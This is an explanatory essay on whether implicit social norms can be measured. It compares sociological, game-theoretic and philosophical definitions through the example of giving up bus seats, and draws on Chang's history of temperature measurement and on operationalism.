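# Can implicit social norms be measured?

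## What are implicit social norms, and why are they said to resist measurement?

A social norm is a rule about behaviour that the members of a group share and mostly know they share. Norms cover serious matters, such as theft and broken promises, and minor ones, such as how loudly to talk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) calls them informal, meaning that they can shape behaviour even if no one has codified them. Sociologists, psychologists, economists and philosophers all study norms but do not agree on what a norm is.

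An elderly woman gets on a city bus with no free seats, and a younger rider stands up and offers her a seat. Most people would recognise a rule at work, but it is harder to say what the rule is and where to look for it.

### The written part and the unwritten part

In some places the rule is written down. TriMet's *Priority seating for seniors and people with disabilities*, a notice from the transit agency of Portland, Oregon, requires riders in the area by the door to move for seniors. Metro Transit's *Priority Seating*, from Minneapolis–St Paul, says riders are expected to offer the seat but not required to. National Seniors' *Should students be given standing orders on public transport?* reports that under one set of Australian rules, anyone who refuses a seat to an elderly person can be fined up to five penalty units of $195 each, while in the Northern Territory a passenger has to stand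 only if the driver asks.

In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) distinguish explicit norms, which people can put into words as rules, from implicit norms, which guide behaviour although nobody can articulate them precisely as a single standard. Their example is conversational distance. People who share a culture generally agree on when someone is standing too close, but cannot give a consistent rule for their judgements. An earlier version, *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024), is worded slightly differently: nobody can articulate an implicit norm in a standardised way, in language the whole community shares. Under that wording, a norm about giving up a seat could be implicit even if each passenger had a rule for it ("anyone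 over seventy", "anyone who looks unsteady"), as long as their rules differed.

A looser definition is more useful for the bus: an implicit norm is one that people apply but have not written down and often cannot state precisely. TriMet's written rule covers only the seats by the door, but a rider two rows further back who stays seated while an old man sways in the aisle may still get looks. "Give your seat to the elderly" also leaves out some of what riders go by, such as how old counts as elderly, whether the duty falls on the nearest rider or the youngest, whether it holds for someone coming off a night shift or for a journey of one stop, and whether the offer might offend a fit sixty-five-year-old. Riders settle such questions in a second or two, so only the core of the norm is explicit.

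### What riders do, approve of and expect

A descriptive norm is what people in a group commonly do, or what others believe they do. An injunctive norm is what the group approves or disapproves of, whether in fact or in people's beliefs. The two can differ considerably. Pagnini, Grosso and colleagues (2025), in *Unexpected events and prosocial behavior*, had an experimenter who looked pregnant board the Milan metro, and recorded whether anyone offered her a seat. Someone did on 37.66% of ordinary rides. Going by conduct alone, the descriptive norm there is to let a pregnant woman stand. It is hard to believe that most riders approve of this, but a count of offered seats cannot show whether they do.

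Behavior can suggest a norm where there is none, or hide one that exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives an example of each. Morning toothbrushing is widespread, but people would brush whether or not they expected others to, so the habit does not depend on a shared rule. Among the Ik, the anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported in 1972 that starving hunter-gatherers hunted alone so that nobody could make them share the catch. An observer would have counted few shared meals, even though the duty to share explained the solitary hunting. A rider who becomes absorbed in a phone as the elderly woman comes down the aisle may similarly be avoiding a duty to offer her the seat.

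Approval needs dividing further, because a rider's own opinion is one thing and the rider's guess about everybody else's opinion is another. Bicchieri, Lindemans and Jiang (2014), in *A structured approach to a diagnostic of collective practices*, a paper about how to study child marriage, separate a person's own normative belief from two kinds of expectation about others. Put as questions to a rider or an observer, the main terms come out like this:

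| Term | Question on the bus |
|---|---|
| Descriptive norm | How often do riders here stand up for elderly passengers? |
| Injunctive norm | Do riders here approve of standing up and disapprove of staying seated? |
| Personal normative belief | Do you think a rider ought to stand up? |
| Empirical expectation | Do you expect the other riders to stand up? |
| Normative expectation | Do you think the other riders believe one ought to stand up? |

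"The other riders" in the last two rows are the reference group, the people whose conduct and approval matter to the person deciding. They might be everyone on the bus or only the three colleagues sitting opposite.

People's own views can differ from the views they attribute to others. In a 1972 survey that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, every landlord interviewed said they would rent to an unmarried couple, but on average they guessed that only half of other landlords would. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, which means that most people are wrong about what most others privately think. The same could be true on a bus if every rider were privately sure that one ought to stand but assumed that the rest did not care.

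For Bicchieri and colleagues, a practice is a social norm only if people keep it up because they expect others to follow it and expect others to think they should. A rider following a private moral rule would stand whatever anyone else did or thought, while a rider following a social norm would stay seated on a route where nobody stood and nobody minded. The two can look identical to an observer, so Bicchieri and colleagues warn against concluding that a widespread practice is due to a social norm.

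### Measuring something nobody can see

Nobody can observe a norm directly. An observer sees riders stand or stay seated, hears what they say about it, and infers a rule. Social scientists use the term "latent construct" for something they infer from its supposed effects, such as answers to questions.

Helpfulness is another latent construct. The 2015 study *A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class* measured it by asking people how often in the past year they had done each of eight things, including offering a seat on a bus or in a public place to a standing stranger, giving directions, and letting a stranger go ahead in a queue. Factor analysis, which identifies answers that rise and fall together, suggested a single factor behind all eight, so the researchers treated the answers as one scale of "everyday helping". This scale measures a person's helpfulness, but a norm belongs to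 a group, so anyone measuring a norm must also decide whose answers to pool.

To operationalise something is to choose a procedure whose result will stand for the thing one wants to measure. In *Great Expectations*, Jameel, Vyas and colleagues (2015) did this for a case very similar to the bus. They asked 41 students with either very many or very few autistic traits to imagine sitting in a full waiting room when a woman comes in looking for a seat. In one version she is elderly and walks with a stick, and in the other she is young and carries a large parcel. The students rated from 1 to 10 how likely they would be to offer her their seat, how sympathetic they felt, and how much she expected the offer. They also explained why they might offer the seat.

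Reliability is how far repeated measurements agree with one another. The repetition may involve the same rider a month later, a second observer at the other end of the bus, or several questions aimed at one construct. For several questions the usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha. If *k* questions vary about equally and correlate with one another at *r* on average, then

α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

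The eight helping questions had an alpha of 0.70, which by this formula means that the average correlation between two questions was only about 0.23. Whether someone gives up seats therefore only weakly predicts whether they lend out their tools, and the combined scale is more reliable than any single answer. Jameel and colleagues instead checked agreement between two raters, who sorted the students' reasons into appeals to a rule and appeals to the woman's needs. The raters agreed 90.73% of the time.

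Validity is how far a procedure measures what it is said to measure, and a reliable procedure is not necessarily valid. In the waiting-room study, the raters classified the answer "She is walking with a stick" under rules because they thought that merely stating the facts implied a rule. But a student who gave that answer could just as well have been thinking of the woman's discomfort. Two raters might agree every time on how to classify the answer and still be wrong about what the student was thinking.

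The choice of question matters as much. Students with many autistic traits rated their own likelihood of helping lower across the ten scenarios, but the two groups rated how much the characters expected help similarly. The groups therefore appear to differ over the norm if it is measured by stated willingness, but not if it is measured by perceived expectation. Even the question about expectation is only similar to the one in the table, because it concerns a single woman rather than the other people in the room, and "expects" can mean either "predicts" or "thinks she is owed".

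The second half of the Milan experiment raises the same problem for counting behaviour. When another experimenter, dressed as Batman, got on by a different door, the rate of offered seats rose from 37.66% to 67.21%. Of the people who offered a seat on those rides, 44% said they had not seen him. Batman's presence presumably did not change the norm about giving up seats to pregnant women, so a count of offers may be reliable and still respond to things other than the norm.

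We can judge whether a procedure is valid only if we know what it is meant to measure. In *Measurement in the Ultimatum and Dictator Games*, Jiménez-Buedo (2026) criticizes experiments in which participants divide money with strangers on this ground. Researchers have treated the sums as a measure of altruism, generosity and sensitivity to norms, often without defining any of these closely. She doubts that this is measurement and notes that it remains unclear what measuring a norm would mean.

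### Three difficulties in one remark

The same worry appears in computer science. In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (2021; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022), Schramowski, Turan and colleagues observe that societies codify some of their norms and establish others implicitly. These norms are everywhere, they write, but hard to measure, and theoretical definitions of them have a reputation for being inconsistent or even contradictory. This matters because the researchers go on to score actions such as "helping old people" with BERT, a language model (a program that has learned statistical patterns from a large body of text), and then check the scores against people's yes-or-no answers. A match between the two is hard to interpret if it is unclear what people's answers measure.

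The definitions that Schramowski and colleagues list next disagree about whether a norm is a rule or an action. The sociologist William Graham Sumner defines norms as informal, unwritten rules whose violation can bring severe punishment, so TriMet's notice would not count as a norm. Another definition, which they take from Peter Katzenstein and co-authors, treats norms as actions that conform to an identity and so let others tell insiders from outsiders.

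Their remark conflates three claims: that the rules are unstated, that they are inconsistent, and that the concept is disputed. Any of these could be true while the other two were false.

A rule can be unstated and still consistent, as in grammar. English speakers say "big red bus" and never "red big bus", and few of them could explain why. Linguists work out the rule from what speakers accept and reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the view that norms are a kind of grammar of social interaction. If Leibo and colleagues are right that people agree on cases, researchers should likewise be able to work out the rule from enough verdicts about who should stand for whom. But the philosophers Evan Westra and Kristin Andrews, cited in the encyclopedia's entry on normative cognition, suggest that some norms may not be represented in individual minds at all, but emerge from repeated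 interaction. Asking riders for verdicts might then miss something that researchers could learn only by watching them together.

People can follow a norm inconsistently even when it is stated explicitly, as when bus riders obey a posted notice on some days and ignore it on others. Baig, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The Impacts of Incentives on Seat Yielding Behavior on the Bus*, found that decisions to yield a seat varied with health, crowding, how long the rider would then have to stand, and the type of passenger in need. Travellers responded more to disabled and pregnant people than to the elderly. Some of this variation may come from riders consistently following a rule with conditions, which looks erratic to an observer who leaves the conditions out. If riders still disagree once the conditions are included, a measurement of the norm would have to report the spread of opinion as well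 as its average.

Scholars can dispute what counts as a social norm even when the rule is written down and almost everyone obeys it. Bicchieri and colleagues, for example, argue that driving on the right is not a social norm, because drivers do it to avoid a crash and not because they think others believe they ought to. They call it a descriptive norm, by which they mean a practice that rests on empirical expectations alone, a narrower sense than the one in the table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on normative cognition, however, gives the rule about which side to drive on as an example of a norm that is also part of formal law. Observing traffic would not resolve this disagreement. Even if scholars agreed on a definition, bus riders would be no more consistent and no better at explaining themselves.

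This kind of dispute particularly threatens validity, since two researchers could agree on every figure and still disagree about what they had measured. How much it hinders measurement in practice is less clear. *Norms* (2025), a chapter in a handbook of moral psychology, concedes that social and moral norms are hard to tell apart without first adopting a theory. But it holds that researchers can still diagnose whether a norm exists in a community, and how strong it is, by starting from a feature that most or all such norms share: people who comply or refuse are sensitive to what others in the community believe.

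## Why do theories of norms disagree about what there is to measure?

Some theorists have defined a norm as a way of acting, others as a value that each member of a group holds, and others as a set of expectations about other people. Each definition requires different evidence, so the same facts can establish a norm under one definition and rule it out under another.

### Customs and values

In *Folkways*, the Yale sociologist Sumner (1906) traced customs to habit. People who face the same need try things out, keep what works with the least pain and copy one another, until individual habits become the custom of the group. He called these customs folkways. Nobody plans them, and people may follow them for a long time before anyone notices that they exist. Once folkways are established, he held, they are uniform and universal within the group. Some become what he called mores, when people come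 to believe that the custom is good for society and feel pressure to conform even though no authority organises it.

To find a folkway, an observer would therefore look for a way of acting that nearly everyone in the group shares. To show that it had become part of the mores, the observer would also need evidence that people think it serves the common good and press others to comply. Morning toothbrushing fits the description of a folkway well, but later theorists use it as a standard example of something that is not a norm.

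The American sociologist Talcott Parsons located norms in the person rather than in the group's conduct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he defined a norm in 1937 as a description of a course of action that people regard as desirable, together with an injunction to act that way in future. In his theory, children absorb their society's values until they want to conform and feel guilt or shame at the prospect of deviating. A researcher following Parsons would ask bus riders whether they personally think people ought to stand for an elderly passenger, then check whether those who say yes do so even when nobody is watching.

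The encyclopedia draws three testable predictions from this theory: norms should change slowly, people's beliefs about what they ought to do should match what they do, and someone who has internalised a norm should follow it whatever others do. The evidence is mostly against these predictions. Strangers can form new norms quickly, and old norms sometimes collapse abruptly. In a 1969 study of racial discrimination, Warner and DeFleur found that behaviour depended mainly on what people believed society wanted of them, and less on what they personally thought was right.

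These findings count against Parsons's explanation of why people conform, but they do not show that he used the word "norm" wrongly. One could keep his definition and accept that norms, in his sense, often influence behavior only weakly.

### Approval, punishment and injunctions

In 1965 another sociologist, Jack Gibbs, separated three elements that earlier definitions had conflated: a collective evaluation of what behaviour ought to be, a collective expectation of what it will be, and reactions to behaviour, including attempts to punish it or bring it about. He distinguished types of norm by how they combine these elements. On the bus, his scheme would require separate measures of what riders approve of, what they predict and what they do to someone who stays seated.

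The political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed a less demanding definition in 1986. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that a norm exists where people regularly act in a certain way and others punish those who do not. An observer could establish this without interviewing anyone. But some social norms carry no sanctions, and people often comply when nobody could catch them. Punishment can also be hard to recognise. If two people deal with each other repeatedly and one stops cooperating, the refusal may violate the norm or punish the other's earlier violation, and the two look the same.

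In 1989, the social theorist Jon Elster distinguished norms from practical advice mainly by the form of the rule. Practical advice has the form "if you want Y, do X". A norm has the form "do X", or "do X if others do", and its followers are not aiming at an outcome. For the norm to be social, people must share it, and their approval and disapproval must help to sustain it, as do the embarrassment, guilt and shame of those who break it. Two riders who give up their seats to a swaying passenger might differ only in their reasons and feelings. One who stands so that the passenger will not fall on him is pursuing an outcome, while one who stands because "one just does" is following a norm.

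Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, disputes that guilt makes people comply with norms. She imagines a man whom others have lied to so often that he no longer expects honesty from them. If he learned that they expected him to tell the truth, he would probably think the expectation illegitimate and lie without guilt. If so, people comply with a norm because they accept it, and guilt is a sign of that acceptance.

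The distinction between descriptive and injunctive norms comes from the work of the psychologist Robert Cialdini. According to *Theory and practice of social norms interventions*, a paper on health programmes, Cialdini and his colleagues defined both kinds as one person's beliefs about the group. Such beliefs are easy to ask about in a survey, and health researchers have used the definitions to study drinking, smoking and hand washing. But *A Review of Norms and Normative Multiagent Systems* quotes a different definition from Cialdini and Trost, in which norms are rules and standards that members of a group understand and that guide behaviour without the force of law. One member's belief about the group can be false, so it is not the same thing as a rule that the group understands.

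### Norms as equilibria of games

Philosophers who use game theory identify a norm by its stability. In a Nash equilibrium, nobody gains by changing only their own choice. David Lewis (1969) analysed conventions this way. If everyone else uses a certain sign language, my best choice is to use it too, because otherwise nobody will understand me. Edna Ullmann-Margalit (1977) applied game theory to a harder problem, in which each person gains by shirking although everyone would be better off if nobody shirked. She argued that norms arise from such situations and solve them.

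Bicchieri describes the solution as a change in the game. Suppose two flatmates share a bathroom and each would rather leave the cleaning to the other. The middle column below shows how each ranks the outcomes. Not cleaning is the better choice whatever the other does, so the bathroom stays dirty. If there is a norm of cleaning, and each flatmate expects the other to follow it and to think it binding, their preferences change to those in the right column.

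| Outcome for one flatmate | Rank without the norm | Rank for a norm follower |
|---|---|---|
| Both clean | Second | Best |
| Only the other cleans | Best | Third |
| Neither cleans | Third | Second |
| Only this flatmate cleans | Worst | Worst |

The new game has two equilibria, one in which both clean and one in which neither does. A follower who stops trusting the other to clean will therefore stop cleaning too.

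A clean bathroom would not prove that this had happened, since one of the flatmates might just be kind. For games of this type, Bicchieri suggests testing people who cooperate whenever they expect others to, by telling them that the other player will have to do the opposite of whatever they do. They must then either exploit the other player or be exploited. A kind person should accept the loss if it is small, but someone who cooperated only because of the norm has no reason to.

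In *Norms as Equilibria*, Lahno surveys accounts of this kind and doubts that a pure theory of rational choice can ever explain normativity, the sense that one ought to comply. The doubt seems fair, because deviating isn't wrong just because nobody gains by it. Everyone on a bus may stay seated because nobody would gain by standing, even if nobody thinks standing is wrong.

### Bicchieri's conditions in full

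Bicchieri's own definition combines preferences with expectations. It concerns a rule *R* for a type of situation *S* in which people's interests conflict but all of them could gain by cooperating. The rule is a social norm in a population *P* if a large enough part of *P* consists of people who each meet two conditions:

1. Contingency: the person knows that *R* exists and that it applies in *S*.
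2. Conditional preference: the person prefers to follow *R* in *S*, provided that she holds the beliefs in (a) and in either (b) or (b′).
   - (a) Empirical expectations: enough people in *P* follow *R* in *S*.
   - (b) Normative expectations: enough people in *P* expect her to follow it.
   - (b′) Normative expectations with sanctions: enough people in *P* expect her to follow it, want her to, and may reward or punish her.

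People who meet both conditions are the rule's conditional followers. The population actually follows the norm if enough of these followers hold the required beliefs and therefore prefer to conform. The alternative in (b′) is there because people differ. Some comply because they find the expectation reasonable, and others comply only if there may be consequences.

A norm can therefore exist while nobody obeys it. If most riders would stand if others did and thought they should, but each believes that the others do not care, the route has a norm even though no one stands. Researchers therefore need evidence of what people would do if their expectations were different. They can look for it by changing those expectations in an experiment or, less precisely, by asking hypothetical questions.

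Some of the wording is imprecise. Each person has her own threshold for how many people are "enough", and it varies with the norm. "Expect" in (b) can refer to a prediction or an obligation, as it could in the waiting-room study, and Bicchieri allows both readings.

In her later chapter, *Diagnosing Norms*, Bicchieri (2017) removes the ambiguity by asking whether people believe that most of their reference network conforms and that most of it thinks one ought to. She also drops the requirement that the situation mix conflict with possible joint gain. Her definition therefore covers cases that her earlier one excluded, such as child marriage, which she counts as a social norm in some societies although it does not appear to protect the wider public from any harm.

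Bicchieri calls her definition a rational reconstruction, meaning that it replaces a vague concept with a precise one and does not describe people's thoughts. Riders who stand up without thinking can still satisfy the definition, as long as they would stop doing so if their expectations changed.

### Norms as grounds for praise and blame

Geoffrey Brennan, Lina Eriksson, Robert Goodin and Nicholas Southwood (2013) give more weight to what people themselves think. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that a principle is a norm in a group when a significant proportion of members have attitudes that support it and a significant proportion know this. The attitudes can be judgements, feelings or expectations, as long as they are the members' own.

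On this view, the purpose of norms is to make people accountable to one another. A norm lets members of a group praise those who comply and blame those who do not, which separates it from a practice or desire that people merely share. To find a norm on the bus, a researcher would ask riders what they think and what they believe other riders think. The researcher would then compare the guesses with the answers, because a rider who wrongly believes that the others approve does not know that they do.

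Most of these theorists explain norms in terms of individual attitudes. In *Social Norms and Social Practices*, Lawless uses Bicchieri as his example of this approach and argues that it is unsustainable because it treats those attitudes as more basic than norms. If he is right, even a thorough survey of riders might record the effects of a norm without recording the norm itself.

### Four characterisations in one paragraph

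The paper on BERT by Schramowski and colleagues gives four characterisations of norms, and each describes a different thing. It credits one of them, unwritten rules whose violation is punishable, to Sumner, and its reference list cites a 1967 article on ethics and metaethics by L. W. Sumner. This is probably a slip, since the wording is closer to William Graham Sumner's account of the mores in *Folkways*. Even then the match is loose, because a folkway is a customary way of acting before it is a rule.

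The English Civil War offers an example of the identity-marking actions that they take from Katzenstein and co-authors. Royalist Cavaliers wore their hair long, and their Puritan opponents wore theirs short. To find a norm of this sort, one would check whether people can tell the groups apart by it.

Lindström and colleagues, as summarised by Schramowski and colleagues, suggest that what people perceive as common largely determines moral norms. Testing this hypothesis requires a way of identifying moral norms other than by what people perceive as common. Peng and colleagues describe normativity as behaviour that conforms to the norms and contracts a society expects people to honour. On this account, the thing to measure is a property of behaviour, which nobody could detect without already knowing the norms.

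Schramowski and colleagues list a type of rule, a type of action, a cause and a property, then adopt a working definition of morality that is none of these. Their definition is based on whether an action itself is right or wrong under a series of rules. Their participants answered yes or no to questions such as "Should I steal money?", which elicit a personal normative belief.

### Two bus routes

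A hypothetical study shows how far the accounts diverge. Researchers survey 100 regular riders on each of two bus routes and, on each route, observe 100 occasions when an elderly passenger boards a full bus.

| Finding | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Someone offered a seat | 30 of 100 occasions | 90 of 100 occasions |
| When nobody did, someone showed disapproval | 3 of 70 occasions | 8 of 10 occasions |
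| Riders who think one ought to stand | 85% | 30% |
| Riders who expect most others to stand | 25% | 90% |
| Riders who believe most others think one ought to | 35% | 90% |
| Riders who know the rule and would follow it only if others did and thought they should | 70% | 75% |

On Route A, most riders privately approve of standing up but do not realise that most others do too. On Route B, most riders stand up and glare at those who do not, although few of them believe in the rule. Is there a norm of standing up on either route?

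| Account | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Sumner's folkways | No, too few people stand | Yes |
| Parsons's internalised values | People share the value but mostly fail to act on it | No, few people hold the value |
| Gibbs's three elements | Evaluation only | Expectation and reactions only |
| Axelrod's punished regularity | No | Yes |
| Elster's injunctions | Unclear without data on reasons and shame | Unclear without data on reasons and shame |
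| Equilibrium | No, most riders do better to stay seated | Yes |
| Cialdini's perceived norms, descriptive and injunctive | No | Yes |
| Bicchieri's conditions | A norm exists, but riders do not follow it | A norm exists, and riders follow it |
| Brennan and co-authors' shared attitudes | No, too few riders know that others approve | No, too few riders approve |

Bicchieri's conditions and those of Brennan and his co-authors both concern what riders think and what they believe about each other, but they give opposite answers on both routes even if everyone accepts the same figures. Suppose the transit agency put up posters on Route A announcing that 85% of riders think one ought to stand, and riders began to stand. Bicchieri would say the posters led riders to follow a norm they already had, while Brennan and his co-authors would say the posters created the norm by turning private attitudes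 into common knowledge.

Whether a route has a norm also depends on cut-offs that the theorists leave open. If 35% counts as a significant proportion, Route A has a norm in Brennan and his co-authors' sense after all. If at least 80% of riders must be conditional followers, neither route has a norm in Bicchieri's sense.

### One definition, several, or whatever suits the study

Legros and Cislaghi (2019), in *Mapping the Social-Norms Literature*, reviewed the existing reviews of theories of norms, a literature they call contradictory at times. They found that the reviews had four questions in common: what social norms are, how they relate to behaviour, how they evolve, and which categories of actors a study of them must consider. They report both consensus and debate on these questions. The common ground is limited. The Communication Initiative's summary of the overview, also titled *Mapping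 the Social-Norms Literature*, describes norms as unwritten rules that members of a group or society share. Most of the theorists above could accept that description, but they disagree about what makes a rule shared (conduct, attitudes, or beliefs about one another) and about whether a rule that nobody obeys is still a norm.

No observation seems able to show which account of norms is right, which is a problem for the view that only one is. On that view, different studies would measure the same thing and their results would add up. Westra and Andrews, in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, describe how this problem has stalled research on animals. Chimpanzees sometimes intervene to prevent infanticide, and some researchers see a social norm in this. Others, who define norms by explicit representations of rules, reply that simpler processes could explain the behaviour. Experiments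 could in principle test whether chimpanzees represent rules, but the results would not persuade researchers who define norms by feelings or by shared intentions. The first group would consider rules unnecessary, and the second would consider them insufficient.

Insisting on one account of norms would also exclude cases that other researchers consider obvious examples. Bicchieri does not insist on one, and writes that the word "norm" has too many uses for any single definition to match them all.

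Another response is to accept that there are several kinds of norm. Westra and Andrews credit the philosopher Elizabeth O'Neill with proposing that researchers classify norms in different ways for different purposes. Bicchieri's scheme is partly pluralist too, since she thinks that one practice can be a custom in one population, a convention in another and a social norm in a third. Pluralism fits the two routes well because they differ in kind, which a single yes-or-no answer would hide. The drawback is that researchers asking how strong a norm is would have to specify its kind every time, and could not compare scores across kinds.

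Westra and Andrews's own pluralism concerns the mental processes behind norms. People may learn a norm because someone tells them about it, because they work out what others want, or because they copy the majority. They may also learn by simple reinforcement, like a person who stands still on an escalator, gets jostled, and walks the next time. Because no single process is common to all norms, Westra and Andrews propose starting with what is visible in a community. They define a "normative regularity" as a pattern of conformity that people maintain by responding to one another in ways that encourage it. These responses can range from gossip to violence, and may include rewards.

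This definition is neutral between theories of the mind, as it is meant to be, but less neutral about norms. Route B has a normative regularity and Route A has none, so the definition implies, with Axelrod and against Bicchieri, that a norm cannot exist unobeyed. Westra and Andrews openly accept that this excludes rules people endorse but seldom practise. They also admit that strong prohibitions are hard to detect if hardly anyone breaks them. Comparing similar communities can help. If left-handed writing is common in one and rare in the other, the second may forbid it, even if no observer ever sees a child punished.

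The remaining response, and the most common in practice, is for researchers to state a working definition for each study, as Schramowski and colleagues did for morality. This causes few problems at first, and it suits a researcher who only wants to know, say, whether posters change what riders do. Problems arise when someone tries to combine the results. *Some Interventions to Shift Meta-Norms Are Effective for Changing Behaviors*, a review of programmes in low- and middle-income countries, describes a fuzzy line between changing norms and changing attitudes. Many of the studies it excluded had measured norms as an outcome, although the programmes had addressed only knowledge and attitudes. The introduction to a collection of papers, *Social norm change*, warns that incompatible definitions also lead researchers in one discipline to overlook advances in another.

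A working definition is still the most defensible choice, provided that researchers publish the separate figures and not only a verdict. Most accounts need some of the same data: what people do, how they react, what they think is right, and what they believe about each other. Readers with those figures can apply whichever definition they prefer, although Elster's would also need data on feelings, and Bicchieri's would need evidence of what people would do under other expectations. A single "norm score" is not enough, because it depends on which question was used. Asking riders whether one ought to stand would give Route A 85 and Route B 30, while asking whether most other riders think one ought to stand would give Route A 35 and Route B 90.

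## Can something be measured before it has an agreed definition?

Even if riders on the two routes answered every question researchers asked, theorists would still disagree about which route has a norm. That disagreement may not rule out measurement. People used thermometers for about two centuries before physicists agreed on a definition of temperature. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, studied how they did this in *Inventing Temperature* (2004).

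### How thermometers escaped a circle

To find out whether mercury makes a good thermometer, a researcher has to measure its volume at a series of temperatures. Those temperatures have to come from a thermometer, so the results are only as reliable as that thermometer. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means "to do with laws"). A researcher observes one quantity, *Y*, and uses a law, *X* = *f*(*Y*), to infer another, *X*, but cannot test the law without already having values for *X*.

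The choice of fluid made a real difference. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the book, gives readings for three thermometers that match at 0 and 100 degrees but not in between:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

One could say that each fluid defines its own temperature, or choose a fluid by convention. But anyone who thought temperature was a real property, and that at most one of these columns could be right, had to improve poor instruments without a correct one to copy.

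People first judged temperature by touch, which ranks things roughly from cold to hot. They came to trust a glass tube with no numbers on it, in which fluid rose as the surroundings grew warmer, because it mostly agreed with touch. They then trusted the tube over touch when the two disagreed. For example, if you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in a bowl of lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, while the fluid in the tube stays at one height.

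To put numbers on a thermometer, makers needed fixed points, which are events that always happen at the same temperature. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained, in a passage quoted in the NYU notes, that every thermometer maker used their own standards. Makers could look for fixed points with an unnumbered tube by marking the height of the fluid and checking whether it returned there each time the event happened. The temperature of boiling water was less steady than people had assumed, because water in a very clean vessel can get hotter than its usual boiling point before it bubbles. The steam above it was steadier, so makers used that instead.

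Once makers had two fixed points, they could divide the space between them into degrees, but thermometers filled with different liquids then disagreed, as the table shows. Ordinary experience was enough to reject water, which shrinks as it warms from 0 to about 4 degrees, so a water thermometer at first falls when the room gets warmer. Choosing between mercury and alcohol required something more. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault tested whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other, as they must if that type is correct. He could do this without knowing the true temperature. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave increasingly different readings at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities gave similar ones. This did not prove that air thermometers were right, but it was a good reason to prefer them.

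William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then used the theory of heat engines to define a temperature that did not depend on any particular substance. He and James Joule used ordinary thermometers in experiments to work out small corrections to the air thermometer. The agreed definition came near the end of the process, and scientists reached it partly by using the instruments it corrected.

Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. The HPS Podcast, which interviewed him about it, describes inquiry as starting from "an imperfect position" and using its own results to correct that position. The NYU notes quote his view that the circle is general, because science needs theories to observe and observations to justify its theories. On this account, nobody finds a foundation outside the circle, but people can still improve their theories and observations.

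People can also catch measurement mistakes without a theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) describes how the English potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of his kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank, because the kilns would have melted any glass thermometer. Converted to Fahrenheit, his scale gave 21,877 degrees for one furnace. The chemist John Frederic Daniell objected that silver melts soon after it turns bright red, as anyone who had melted it could see, whereas Wedgwood's figures put its melting point at four and a half times red heat.

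### Do norms have fixed points?

In *How scientists made temperature measurable*, Granados Mateo asks what had to be stable before temperature could be measured. Part of the answer is that ice melts at the same temperature in Paris and in London. The nearest equivalent for norms is a judgment almost everyone shares, such as that it is unacceptable to push an elderly woman out of her seat. Researchers could use such judgments to anchor a scale, but each is fixed only for a particular group and period. Smoking on a bus, for example, was once acceptable in many places and is now close to the unacceptable end of the scale.

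Publishing a measurement can also change the norm, as the posters on Route A would. A thermometer also slightly warms or cools the water it measures, but a physicist can calculate by how much.

Later results can correct some earlier beliefs about norms. The survey of landlords showed that their guesses about one another were wrong, much as the tube of fluid corrected judgments of temperature made by touch. No instrument could correct the landlords in the same way about what they themselves approved of, because on several accounts their approval is part of what makes the norm.

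A bigger difference is that the thermometers, apart from water's odd behaviour near freezing, put things in the same order. Whatever is hotter by mercury is hotter by alcohol, so correcting one scale can make the two agree. The two measures of the bus routes put them in opposite orders. Route A scores higher on what riders privately think and Route B on what they expect of each other, so no adjustment of either scale could reconcile them.

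This suggests that "norm" covers several attributes, as "heat" once did. In the 1760s the chemist Joseph Black noticed that melting ice absorbs heat without getting warmer, so he distinguished the amount of heat in an object from its temperature. Research on norms may similarly end with several good measures and no single quantity called the norm, which would still be progress.

*The Problem of Coordination and the Pursuit of Structural Constraints in Psychology* argues that psychology has advanced slowly partly because psychologists have mostly failed to acknowledge the problem of how an observed quantity relates to an unobserved one. Philosophers and psychologists have still proposed several ways to deal with it.

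### Letting the procedure define the norm

The physicist Percy Bridgman produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him. Every existing gauge broke at these pressures, so he had to invent new ways of measuring them as he went. In 1927 he proposed that a concept means nothing more than the operations we use to measure it, a view others called operationalism. Under operationalism, length measured with a ruler and length measured with light signals, as for the distance to the moon, are strictly two concepts. They may share a name if their results match wherever both methods work.

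An operationalist could say that the norm on Route A simply is the percentage of riders who answer yes to a stated question. On this view, no prior definition is needed, and the figures of 85% and 35% do not conflict because they measure different concepts.

The philosopher Donald Gillies objects that on this view every measure is automatically valid. If the norm is just the rate at which people offer seats, then the norm itself nearly doubled in the Milan experiment when someone dressed as Batman boarded. An operationalist might answer that the description of the operation was incomplete. Bridgman was willing to go into detail, and asked whether someone measuring a moving streetcar should jump on from behind with the ruler or let the car pick them up in front. But then every costume and every wording of a question defines a separate norm, and researchers can't apply what they learn about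 one to another. Carl Hempel made the same objection about physics, where he thought concepts would multiply endlessly.

Bridgman later conceded that his slogan went too far. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, psychologists kept a milder version, in which an operational definition is only a researcher's provisional choice of indicators. Most studies of norms use working definitions of this kind. These definitions make a study repeatable, but they don't establish whether it measures anything beyond the answers it collects.

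### Checking a measure against predictions

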